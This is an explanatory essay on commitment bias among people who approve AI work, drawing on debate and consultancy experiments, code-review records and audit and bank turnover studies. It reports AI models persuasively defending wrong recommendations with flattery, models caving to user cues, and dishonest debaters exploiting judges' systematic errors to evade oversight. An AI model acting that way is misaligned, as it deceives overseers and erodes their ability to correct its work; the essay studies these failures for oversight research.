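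The researchers recorded 4,339 prompts and found that the model's replies to challenges tended to escalate. At first it produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. When consultants pressed harder, it apologised, complimented them and assured them of its effort, but kept the recommendation. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of logical arguments, claims to credibility and attempts to build rapport. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* also describes the model producing large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment.

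In a commentary on the study, Downes doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it didn't, the recommendation the model defended wasn't necessarily wrong. Downes also points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023. To measure how much the model's arguments changed people's minds, researchers would need to compare these consultants with others whose model expressed uncertainty or gave its evidence only once.

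Some newer models have the opposite fault of giving in too easily. In the experiment with AI judges described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned more than a third of its correct verdicts when a cue pointed the other way. Either fault could reinforce a developer's earlier approval. An agent that defends its work will tell a developer who doubts the code that it is fine, and one that gives in easily may say the same if the developer asks, "It wasn't the retry code, was it?"

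The agent's defence is weak evidence that the code is sound if the agent would have defended faulty code in much the same way. After the incident report, a reasonable developer with the earlier odds was 43% confident that the code was sound. If the agent defends sound code 95% of the time and faulty code 85% of the time, hearing the defence should raise that confidence to 46%. A developer who instead treats the defence like a careful review by an independent colleague, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25, will become 63% confident and will probably leave the code in place.

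The agent can also write a fluent defence arguing that the other two changes are more likely causes. If the developer pastes it into the incident discussion, colleagues may take it for the developer's own analysis. The developer may also become more certain, if arguing for a position helps to persuade the person who argues for it, as the experiments on tuition fees suggest.

If a fresh reviewer asks the same agent and hears the same arguments, the agent's defence of the code might mislead the reviewer and the approver equally and add nothing to $B$. But the approver may be more exposed to that defence, because they probably worked with the agent before and may still have the conversation open. They may also ask it why the code is safe, whereas a fresh reviewer would ask what could be wrong with it. An experiment could test this by giving approvers and fresh reviewers the same agent and recording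 what each group asks.

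## Debate experiments with judges who already hold an answer

A developer who asks the agent about the double charges hears only the agent's side. In a debate, a second AI system would argue that the retry code caused them, and the developer would decide between the two. Several experiments have tested debate on human judges who gave an answer before the arguments began, so researchers can count how many changed their minds and in which direction.

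### How a debate session runs

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates about short stories that the judge had not read. The judge first gave a probability for each of two answers. Two debaters, who had read the story, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge and debaters then took turns until the judge chose to stop.

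Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for one answer. Researchers normally pick that answer at random, so the consultant is wrong half the time. When the experts were people, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Later studies used AI debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that human judges did better than AI judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges instead of human ones and included a baseline in which the judge answered without help.

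These early studies provide little evidence about how judges revise their opinions. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge started with between 45% and 55% confidence in each answer, and so had almost no opinion to revise.

Judges who start with a real opinion provide a partial test of commitment bias. Researchers can separate those who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one, and see whether good arguments change the minds of those who were wrong. But people usually record an answer because they believe it, so if they later keep it, that could be because they recorded it or because of whatever made them believe it.

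### Judges with strong views on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States. Half had mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones.

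In each session, the judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of argument followed, with one or two copies of GPT-4o. The judge then answered again and explained the decision in writing. The models could cite reliable and unreliable sources, which the judge couldn't open.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate helped mainstream judges and sceptics about equally, by 6.9 and 7.0 points. The two groups had also begun the debates with similar accuracy (64% and 62%), so a judge's general view of the pandemic was a weak predictor of whether their answer to a particular claim was right.

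All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked the 51 who had engaged most thoughtfully to judge the debates. Practice and selection could therefore explain some of debate's ten-point lead over consultancy in final accuracy.

### What judges did when an AI contradicted them

The consultancies are more useful for studying revision, because chance decided whether the AI supported or contradicted the judge's first answer.

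| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge changed answer | Judge ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 10.4% | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% | 18.9% |

Judges changed their answer in 133 of the 223 sessions (60%) in which the consultant contradicted them, compared with 31 of 225 (14%) in which the consultant agreed with them. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless write that disagreement "frequently triggers resistance". Accuracy in the contradicted sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7% because judges gave up 71 right answers and corrected only 62 wrong ones, so more resistance would have helped.

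Judges' first answers still had some influence on their final ones. When the consultant was wrong, judges who had agreed with it from the start sided with it at the end in 81% of sessions, compared with 51% for judges who had initially disagreed. When it was right, the figures were 90% and 75%. These gaps of 30 and 15 points probably overstate any effect of commitment to the recorded answer, because they also reflect what the judges already knew or believed about the claim.

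Sceptics changed their answer in 52% of the sessions in which the consultant contradicted them, compared with 66% for mainstream judges. Most of that difference came from sessions where the judge was right and the consultant was wrong. Sceptics kept the right answer in 60.9% of these sessions, and mainstream judges in 39.5%.

Overall, judges ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for the right answer and in 37% when it argued for the wrong one. If these rates held, judges would be about as accurate with a consultant that was right 70% of the time as with debate. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right 79% of the time, which is better than debate but worse than the 90% they would get by accepting everything the consultant says.

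Consultancy also left judges overconfident. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. After consultancy, judges' score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, when always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. After debate, it improved from 0.272 to 0.231.

In the payments case, an AI critic that wrongly blamed the retry code might persuade the developer to withdraw a correct approval. A study that measured only stubbornness would miss this mistake.

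### Protecting right answers and correcting wrong ones

Debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from judges who started with the right answer. They abandoned it in 43 of 283 cases after a debate (15%) and 85 of 275 after a consultancy (31%). Judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it at nearly the same rate in both formats, in 74 of 165 cases after a debate (45%) and 79 of 173 after a consultancy (46%). These figures are calculated from the published percentages.

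The consultancy figure combines sessions with helpful consultants and sessions with misleading ones. When a correct consultant contradicted a wrong judge, the judge switched in 75% of sessions, compared with 45% in debates, probably because a debate always includes someone defending the judge's first answer. A developer who had approved faulty code would hear one AI explain the fault and another defend the code, which would give them a ready-made argument for standing by the approval. Debate may therefore protect sound approvals better than it overturns bad ones.

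### Why confidence is not commitment

Confident judges were harder to correct. After a debate, judges who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one in 61.5% of sessions (16 of 26) if their initial confidence was low (below 40), 50.0% (35 of 70) if it was moderate (40 to 70) and 33.3% (23 of 69) if it was strong (above 70). These samples are fairly small.

Confident judges' reluctance to change their answers looks like commitment, but they also had better reasons to keep them. About 70% of their first answers were right, compared with about 56% for the other judges. By Bayes' rule, it should take stronger evidence to change their minds.

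Confident judges were no less likely than unsure ones to abandon right answers, though, and they should have been if better reasons were the whole explanation. Judges abandoned right answers in 12% of debates when their confidence was low, 20% when it was moderate and 13% when it was strong. Some confident judges may therefore have been stubborn about their mistakes, although the low-confidence figure is based on only 34 right answers.

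Confidence and commitment also don't always occur together. A developer might approve code despite serious doubts because a release is due, then defend it fiercely when it fails. A colleague who never approved the code might feel certain that it is sound.

### Judges who knew little about the topic

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on subjects few of them knew well, such as exascale computing and mirror-image molecules. Each person judged one session, which avoids the practice effects in the COVID-19 study. Participants chose between two statements and gave their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

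Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate group (p = 0.028). Among the 80 in the consultancy group, it fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Consultancy still raised average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did (58 to 68).

The debate group had started ten points lower, which complicates the comparison. If a group starts with unusually many wrong answers and some were guesses, its score tends to rise when people guess again, an effect called regression to the mean. In the debate group, 54 people began wrong and 38 began right, and 23 changed their answer. If everyone had been equally likely to switch, about 13 or 14 people would have moved from wrong to right and 9 or 10 from right to wrong, a gain of about four points. The actual split was 19 to 4, a gain of 16 points. On this calculation, random switching explains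 about a quarter of the improvement.

Comparing only the final scores avoids crediting debate for the group's low starting scores. The debate group finished 8.9 points ahead, but the 95% interval of roughly −6 to 24 is too wide to show whether debate helped.

Two more groups in the same study read debates in the same way before discussing them, and their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points. Across all three groups, 324 people went from 48.5% accuracy to 58.6%. Because they started so close to 50%, regression to the mean should have little effect, so ten points is a better estimate than the headline figure of 16. Effort may also matter, since the group with the smallest gain was paid the least, averaging £10.40 an hour compared with about £17 in the other two.

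| Study and method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate (three groups) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

As in the COVID-19 study, debate corrected no more wrong answers than consultancy did, but people abandoned far fewer right answers with debate. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues found that people moved less toward the model's choice when they read arguments for both answers.

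The study also tested whether people apply what they learn from a debate to related questions. For example, someone might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s and then answer a question about an air accident in 2000. The 89 people in this group got 58.4% of the new questions right (interval 49% to 67%), so they may have been guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, because this score is almost the same as the main debate group's 57.6%. But the interval for the difference runs from −15 to 13 points, which is compatible with full transfer or with none. Whether the benefit carries over matters for the developer, who might accept that the retry code was faulty and still not recheck other changes by the same agent.

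People who were less confident in their first answer gained about four points more from debate than confident people did. The difference was in the same direction as in the COVID-19 study, but it was not statistically significant no matter how the researchers divided the sample (p > 0.15 each time).

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues also looked at whether groups of judges do better than individuals. They sorted judges who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and used each group's majority answer. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate accuracy to 65.3%.

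Much of that gain is arithmetic. If each of three independent judges is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which is further from 50% than $p$ is. Individual accuracy of 48.5% gives a majority accuracy of 47.8%, and 58.6% gives 62.8%. Voting therefore turns a ten-point improvement in individuals into a 15-point improvement in groups, even though nobody has learned anything more. It also makes matters worse when most judges share an error. At an individual accuracy of 40%, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

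Weighting judgments by confidence makes sense because those given with high confidence *after* a debate were more often correct. Accuracy was 61.3% across all the judgments examined and 75.0% among those with confidence of at least 85, though only 28% of judgments reached that level.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people who had read a debate discussed it in small online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, as six people moved to the right answer and seven moved away from it. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, 105 people discussed the question with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance, and their confidence rose from 71 to 76.

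A meeting about the double charges could likewise make everyone more confident without bringing them closer to the cause. But these participants had all read the same debate, so they had little to tell each other. Colleagues at the shop would know different things, such as what else went live that day, so a meeting could help them more.

### What the judges had not done

Every judge in these two studies recorded an opinion about viruses or aircraft before the AI had argued for anything, and nothing depended on that opinion. None of them had approved a piece of AI work. The high rates of switching in the consultancies may therefore be weak evidence about real approvers.

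Neither study had a group that heard the arguments without answering first. Researchers could easily add one by asking a random half of the judges for a first answer and letting the others go straight to the debate. If the judges who answered first ended up less accurate, or closer to the views that people like them usually start with, recording an answer would be a likely cause. Judges who skip the question may still form an opinion silently, though, and Luu and Stocker's work on vision suggests that a silent opinion can have much the same effect.

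A test of approval itself could use the three-group design described earlier, with a debate about the code in place of the incident report.

### When a debater can predict the judge's mistakes

These experiments measure how often judges err on average, but a debater trained to win might learn to find the particular questions that judges get wrong, which researchers call judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata shows that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win.

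In theoretical versions of debate, the debaters break a large question into smaller ones until a human can settle what remains. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, supposes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of ordinary questions. Even then, skilled debaters can steer toward unusual questions, because they choose which ones to ask. If people are wrong on 1% of a million possible questions, a dishonest debater has 10,000 to aim for.

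*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also from the institute, argues that training with debate might be enough in low-stakes settings, where a few mistakes are acceptable. However, a debater that can deliberately find the judge's mistakes could cause many more mistakes than are acceptable.

One remedy in the post is to let the opposing debater overwrite the human's answers on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions. The first debater can then win only with an argument that survives any set of errors of that size. A reader objected that the questions relevant to a single dispute may make up less than $\varepsilon$ of all questions, in which case the opponent could overwrite them all and defeat a true claim.

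Commitment bias would be useful to a dishonest debater because it favours a known side. Suppose the developer is 90% confident in the retry code, with odds of 9 to 1, and gives evidence against it a weight $w$. To make the developer think the code is probably faulty, an honest debater needs evidence with a strength of more than

$$9^{1/w} \text{ to } 1$$

A developer who gives the evidence full weight will change their mind if it is stronger than 9 to 1, but one who gives it half weight needs evidence stronger than 81 to 1. The dishonest debater only has to keep the developer from changing their mind.

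A debater could use a log of past approvals to see which questions to steer toward. The people running the debate could use the same log to send those questions to a different judge. Voudouris, Witte and Akata suggest that diverse juries may reduce the danger, but jurors who had all approved the code could share the same bias, and a majority vote would then preserve it. The voting results from Carro and colleagues don't test this, because their debaters argued for assigned statements and didn't know what the judge believed.

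## Records of code review

Unlike the judges in the debate experiments, software developers approve AI work every day, and the sites that host their code record each decision. On GitHub, a person or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request. Reviewers can approve it, ask for changes, or only comment, often on particular lines. Someone then merges the change into the main code. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert it (undo it with another change) or keep it and fix the fault.

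Code review is probably the largest public record of people judging AI work. The AIDev dataset covers more than 932,000 pull requests and identifies the ones that agents wrote. Researchers have mainly used such records to study reviewers' first decisions, so there is much more evidence about how people approve AI work than about how they reverse an approval.

### Approval rates that rise with experience

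Yu and colleagues used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests, covering 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Approvals made up 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth of each person's record and 42.4% in the last tenth. The typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, so a tenth is fewer than two, and comparing halves gives a more stable result. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

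The same people also wrote 22% fewer inline comments per review, down from 1.01 in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half to 13.5 hours in the second.

In the same repositories, approval of agent-written code rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% to 29.1% by June. (The July figure for human-written code is lower still, but comes from only 207 reviews.) Reviewers therefore didn't simply become more lenient about all code. However, agents may have taken over the routine work during those months, leaving people to write the changes that are harder to approve.

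Yu and colleagues offer three interpretations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserves more trust. They may have faced a growing backlog and approved when in doubt. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less after many reviews in which nothing went wrong. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a rank correlation of −0.56). They argue that if trust were the whole explanation, reviewers would approve more but inspect just as closely.

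That argument treats comments as a measure of inspection, but they measure it only partly. If the code improved, an equally careful reviewer would find fewer problems to comment on. Approval and commenting are also linked mechanically, because a reviewer can approve without writing anything but has to write something in a review that neither approves nor requests changes. The study does not measure code quality, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents got better. All four main agents received updates during 2025.

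Yu and colleagues found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. But each person's experience grows over time, and 17 reviews are too few to separate the two well. Reviewers who worked with several agents also became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, so it is less likely that improvement in one agent produced the trend.

The reviewer may also often be the person who gave the agent its task. With practice, people may write better instructions and get better code back. Approval would then rise with experience for agent-written changes only, even if reviewers stayed just as careful.

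All of these explanations concern how readily people approve new work. Yu and colleagues didn't track whether reviewers later withdrew their approvals, and reviewers who approve casually might withdraw approval just as casually, so the study is not evidence that people are reluctant to reverse a decision.

Habituation would still matter when a fault report arrives, because it makes an earlier approval weaker evidence that the code is sound. Suppose that after many routine approvals the developer at the online shop passes 95% of sound changes and 70% of faulty ones, instead of 90% and 40%. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.36 and raises the odds that the code is sound from 4:1 to 5.4:1. After the incident report, a reasonable approver should be 31% confident in the code, compared with 43% if the first review had been careful. A developer who hasn't noticed that their reviews have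 become shallower will still be 43% confident. An observer could mistake that 12-point error for commitment bias, although it comes from overrating the first review.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, and 19.4% would block a human-written one.

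These answers don't necessarily conflict with the records. In January 2025, the reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved agent-written code less often than human-written code, and the order reversed only later. The survey may reflect the standard people start with, or the one they think they should apply. Rahman, Alam and colleagues also describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

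### How often a person reviews the change at all

Some agent-written changes have no human approver who could later defend them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found that a person had visibly taken part in reviewing only 15.9% of them. AI agents alone had reviewed about 23%, and the other 61.4% had no recorded review.

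Much of this reflects which projects use agents. In repositories with both kinds of pull request, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent-written ones and 30.8% of the human-written ones. The figures also understate human attention, because Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if someone had approved it silently.

Bodkin and colleagues counted any formal review by a person other than the author, and got much higher figures. They studied merged pull requests in AI research repositories belonging to 224 organisations. People had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when every contributor counted equally, so the most prolific contributors seem to account for it. The lowest rates were for 42 accounts that used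 automation to submit at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and fewer than 30% at the lowest point after that.

Reviewers also now write fewer comments per line of code. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for other changes. But the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, so the rate would have fallen to about 35% even if reviewers had written as many comments as before. Reviewers may therefore be making the same effort on far more code, which still leaves each line with less scrutiny.

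In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds over AI-generated code than over human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations began with a person reviewing an agent's work.

The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, but some probably consist of instructions to the agent. In repositories with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, Duma and colleagues classified 26% of human comments on the agent-written ones as directions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. A reviewer who has guided an agent through several repairs has helped make the code. They know more about it than someone who only clicked "approve", but they may also have more of their own work to defend.

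### Twice the output without a higher revert rate

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% of them carried the company's AI label. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

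| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of human-reviewed changes with no written comment rose from about 56% to 69%. The record doesn't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment read it closely or barely looked at it.

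Despite all this, reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Their number did grow, but more slowly than output. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The AI-written code may have been as sound as the code that came before it. Alternatively, people may have gone back to check less often. A simple breakdown of the revert rate shows why it can't settle the matter:

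$$r = f \times d \times u$$

Here $f$ is the share of changes with a serious fault, $d$ is the share of those faults that someone traces to the right change, and $u$ is the share of traced faults that the team handles by reverting the change instead of patching it. If 4% of changes have a serious fault, people trace half of those faults, and the team handles half of the traced faults by reverting, then the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and the share of faults traced halves to 25%, the revert rate is still 1%.

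More commitment bias would make the company's record look better, because it would lower the revert rate in two ways. An approver who blames another change for the fault reduces $d$, and one who accepts that the approved change caused it but insists on patching rather than reverting reduces $u$.

Patching may have become more common. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written code. They checked whether developers tended to open a fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change. Fixes were no more likely than new features, but the company's data didn't show which files each change touched, so a fix could have been unrelated to the AI-written change.

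Growth in the number of changes can also make the revert rate look too low, because this month's reverts often undo changes from an earlier, smaller month. The effect is probably modest here. The company's volume grows about 9% a month, so a one-month delay would make the rate look about 8% lower than it is. He and colleagues conclude that their evidence counts against a sudden drop in quality but can't rule out some harm to quality, since many defects and incidents don't show up as reverts.

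### Developers who found the bug later

Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh and found that 115 (99.1%) had accepted AI-written code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. For 78.5%, this had happened more than once or twice. Only a quarter said they read every line of the code before running it.

The 99.1% figure is weaker evidence of bad code than it looks, because the question covered every change a person had ever accepted. Even if only one change in a thousand had a subtle bug, a developer who accepted 4,600 changes would have a 99% chance of accepting at least one bug. Developers who said they read more carefully reported fewer of these bugs (a rank correlation of −0.53), but both answers came from the same people's memories.

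Latif and colleagues didn't report how the developers reacted when the bug appeared, such as whether they fixed it at once or spent a day blaming something else. But the survey suggests that researchers could easily find people who have been in the same position as the developer at the shop.

In an older field study, *A Tale from the Trenches* (2020), Chattopadhyay and colleagues observed developers at their everyday work and linked about 70% of the actions that developers later reversed to at least one cognitive bias. Bias does seem to lead developers into work they then have to undo. However, this figure leaves out the mistakes that nobody reversed, which are the ones an approver who won't reconsider would leave in place.

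### Inspecting the same document twice

Software engineers were studying repeat inspections long before AI agents wrote code. *Investigating the effect of a second software inspection cycle* (Biffl, Halling and Kohle, 2000) reports an experiment in which 31 teams searched a requirements document for defects, then inspected a version with the defects they had found removed. *Investigating the Cost-Effectiveness of Reinspections in Software Development* (Biffl, Freimut and Laitenberger, 2001) used data from 31 student teams to compare the costs and benefits of a second inspection. The second inspection brought significantly smaller benefits than the first, but it was still cost-effective for most teams under conservative assumptions.

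The same teams appear to have done both rounds. If so, people can find worthwhile defects in something they have already inspected, which is evidence that a second review by the same person can do more than repeat the first.

Fewer defects remained for the second round, and they were probably the harder ones, so its smaller benefit is not evidence of commitment bias. Suppose a document has 50 easy defects and 50 hard ones, and in each round a team finds 70% of the remaining easy defects and 20% of the remaining hard ones. The first round finds 35 easy and 10 hard defects, for a total of 45. That leaves 15 easy and 40 hard, and the second round finds about 18 or 19 of them. The team's overall success rate drops from 45% to 34%, even though its members are as careful and open-minded as before.

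To detect a bias, researchers would need fresh teams to inspect the same corrected document as the returning teams. If the fresh teams found 45% of the remaining defects and the returning teams found 34%, something about having done the first inspection would be causing the returning teams to miss more defects. The cause might be commitment, or it might be that people who read a page twice tend to look in the same places.

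The inspectors also had less to defend than a code reviewer does, because they finished the first round with a list of problems, while the developer at the shop finished with an approval.

### Timing the revert

Repositories could supply a more direct test. A researcher could collect fault reports about agent-written changes, note who approved each change and who handled the report, and measure how long the team took to revert the change. If reverts took longer when the approver also handled the report, commitment bias would be one possible reason.

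The sample has to begin with fault reports, because a sample that began with reverts would omit every case in which the approver never agreed to undo the change, and those cases are the most important. With survival analysis, a standard method, a researcher can keep reports that are still open when the study ends and treat them as cases that lasted at least that long.

Teams also don't assign fault reports at random, which is a bigger difficulty. Urgent faults may go to whoever is on duty, while minor ones wait for the person who knows the code. Suppose everyone reverts a severe fault after one hour and a minor one after 24. If 20% of the approvers' cases are severe and 60% of their colleagues' cases are, approvers will average 19.4 hours and colleagues 10.2, so approvers would look almost twice as slow even without any bias.

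Agent-written code could make this selection worse. In the survey by Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 29.3% of practitioners gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one. A team with no human author to ask may send the approver all the reports that nobody else understands, which would take the longest no matter who handled them.

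Duty rotas offer a partial solution to selection bias. Many teams decide weeks in advance who will respond to incidents, so whether the approver is on duty when a fault appears is close to random. Comparing incidents of similar severity within one team would remove much of this selection bias.

It wouldn't remove the difference in knowledge between approvers and colleagues. An approver who has read the code may find the cause sooner, or may see a safe patch where a colleague would have to revert. Researchers could compare approvers with colleagues who commented on the same change without approving it, but some of those colleagues probably held back because they had doubts. Researchers could also measure the gap between approvers and colleagues separately for agent-written and human-written changes. If reading the code helps equally with both, any difference between the two gaps must have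 another cause. That comparison would show whether commitment is stronger for AI work, but it would miss a bias equally strong for both.

The study would need a fairly large company. Let $q$ be the share of faults that the approver handles, and $h$ the approvers' rate of reverting at any given moment, as a fraction of their colleagues' rate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of reverts needed is about

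$$\frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2}{q\,(1-q)\,(\ln h)^2}$$

If approvers handle a fifth of the faults and revert at 80% of their colleagues' rate, that comes to roughly 990 reverts. The company that He and colleagues studied produced 196,212 pull requests in 28 months. If it reverted one in a hundred, it would have nearly 2,000 reverts, though some would lack a human approver or a clear fault report.

The same records could show whether approvers who wrote a reason for their verdict stick to it longer than those who approved without giving one, as the idea of self-persuasion predicts. People who write reasons have probably also read the code more carefully, so a researcher would have to control for that.

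A quick revert can also be a mistake. At the online shop, a colleague who reverts the agent's code within minutes may have removed the wrong one of the three changes. The study should count how often teams later restore the code they reverted. If colleagues revert faster than approvers but have to restore the code much more often, the approvers may have been right to take longer.

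## Bank, audit and inspection records when the original decision-maker is replaced

If people are slow to see faults in what they approved, more faults should be found when someone else takes over. Banks appoint new chief executives, accounting firms assign new partners to old clients, and regulators send different inspectors to the same plant. Each newcomer is roughly comparable to a fresh reviewer, and researchers can use the records to check whether more problems are found after the change.

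But newcomers differ from their predecessors in ways besides not having approved the work. They can blame old problems on someone else, and they may have the job only because something had already gone wrong. They also have no friends at the plant and know less about it.

### Bad loans under new executives

When a bank expects borrowers to default, it sets money aside as a provision, which lowers its reported profit. When it gives up on a loan, it writes the loan off. Executives have some choice about when to do either, so those responsible for a loan can put off admitting that the loan is bad.

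Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, tested the idea behind Staw's investment experiment on nine years of data from 132 California banks. They expected banks to recognize more bad loans after senior managers left, and this turnover did predict both loan-loss provisions and write-offs.

Staw and colleagues found that provisions and write-offs did not predict which managers left, which suggests that boards were not replacing managers because of bad loans. But this test covers only losses the bank had already recorded. If managers were hiding bad loans, a board that suspected it could have replaced them before the losses appeared in the accounts.

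Compulsory retirement avoids this problem. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) covers 21 government-owned Indian banks whose chief executives must leave at 60. These banks changed chief executive 79 times between 2002 and 2013, and their earlier performance did not predict the timing. In a new chief executive's first quarter, provisions rose by 1.1 percentage points (95% interval roughly 0.1 to 2.1) from an average of 13.0% of income. Provisions did not change in the outgoing executive's last quarter, and the increase did not continue after the newcomer's first.

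Sarkar and colleagues tested three explanations. The first is a "big bath", in which newcomers report as many losses as possible while they can still blame the predecessor, so that later profits look better. The second is "truth-telling", in which newcomers reveal losses that the predecessor had hidden. This is the closest of the three to what commitment bias would produce. The third is self-protection, in which newcomers who can't judge the loans they inherited prepare for the worst.

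| Measure | Big bath | Truth-telling | Self-protection | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions | Up | Up | Up | Up 8.5% |
| Link between provisions and the next quarter's bad loans | No change | Stronger | Stronger | Stronger |
| Lending in the first year | No change | Down | Down | Down 7% |
| Share price around the first results | No change | Up | Down | Down 1.7% |

Sarkar and colleagues favour self-protection over truth-telling as the explanation, but only the share price distinguishes the two. That test depends on what investors already suspected. They might welcome a clean-up of losses they knew about, but unexpected losses would lower the share price even if the newcomer was only being honest.

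The evidence against a big bath is also weaker than it looks. In ordinary quarters, provisions had a slightly negative relationship with the next quarter's bad loans (a coefficient of −0.022). In a newcomer's first quarter, the coefficient was 0.023 higher, or about zero. Newcomers' provisions were therefore less misleading than usual, but they still barely predicted which banks would have more bad loans.

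### Old errors under new audit partners

An audit is more like re-review than a loan portfolio is, because the same partner at an accounting firm signs off a company's accounts every year, and an error found later casts doubt on accounts the partner approved earlier. In the United States, the lead partner must leave a client after five years.

*U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) compared companies that changed audit partner with companies that didn't. It identified the changes from companies' public letters to the financial regulator, which sometimes name the partner. Misstatements, which are material errors in a year's accounts, were about as common after a change as before, but companies discovered and announced more restatements, which correct accounts already published.

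New audit partners apparently didn't prevent more errors, but more old errors came to light, as one would expect if outgoing partners were reluctant to reopen accounts they had approved. If the new partners were simply better auditors, they should have prevented more errors too.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data on six large accounting firms, covering 17,903 annual audits and 3,852 changes of partner. They found more announcements of restatements in a partner's first two years with a client. Five other measures of audit quality showed no clear trend over a partner's tenure, and Gipper and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the benefits of a "fresh look".

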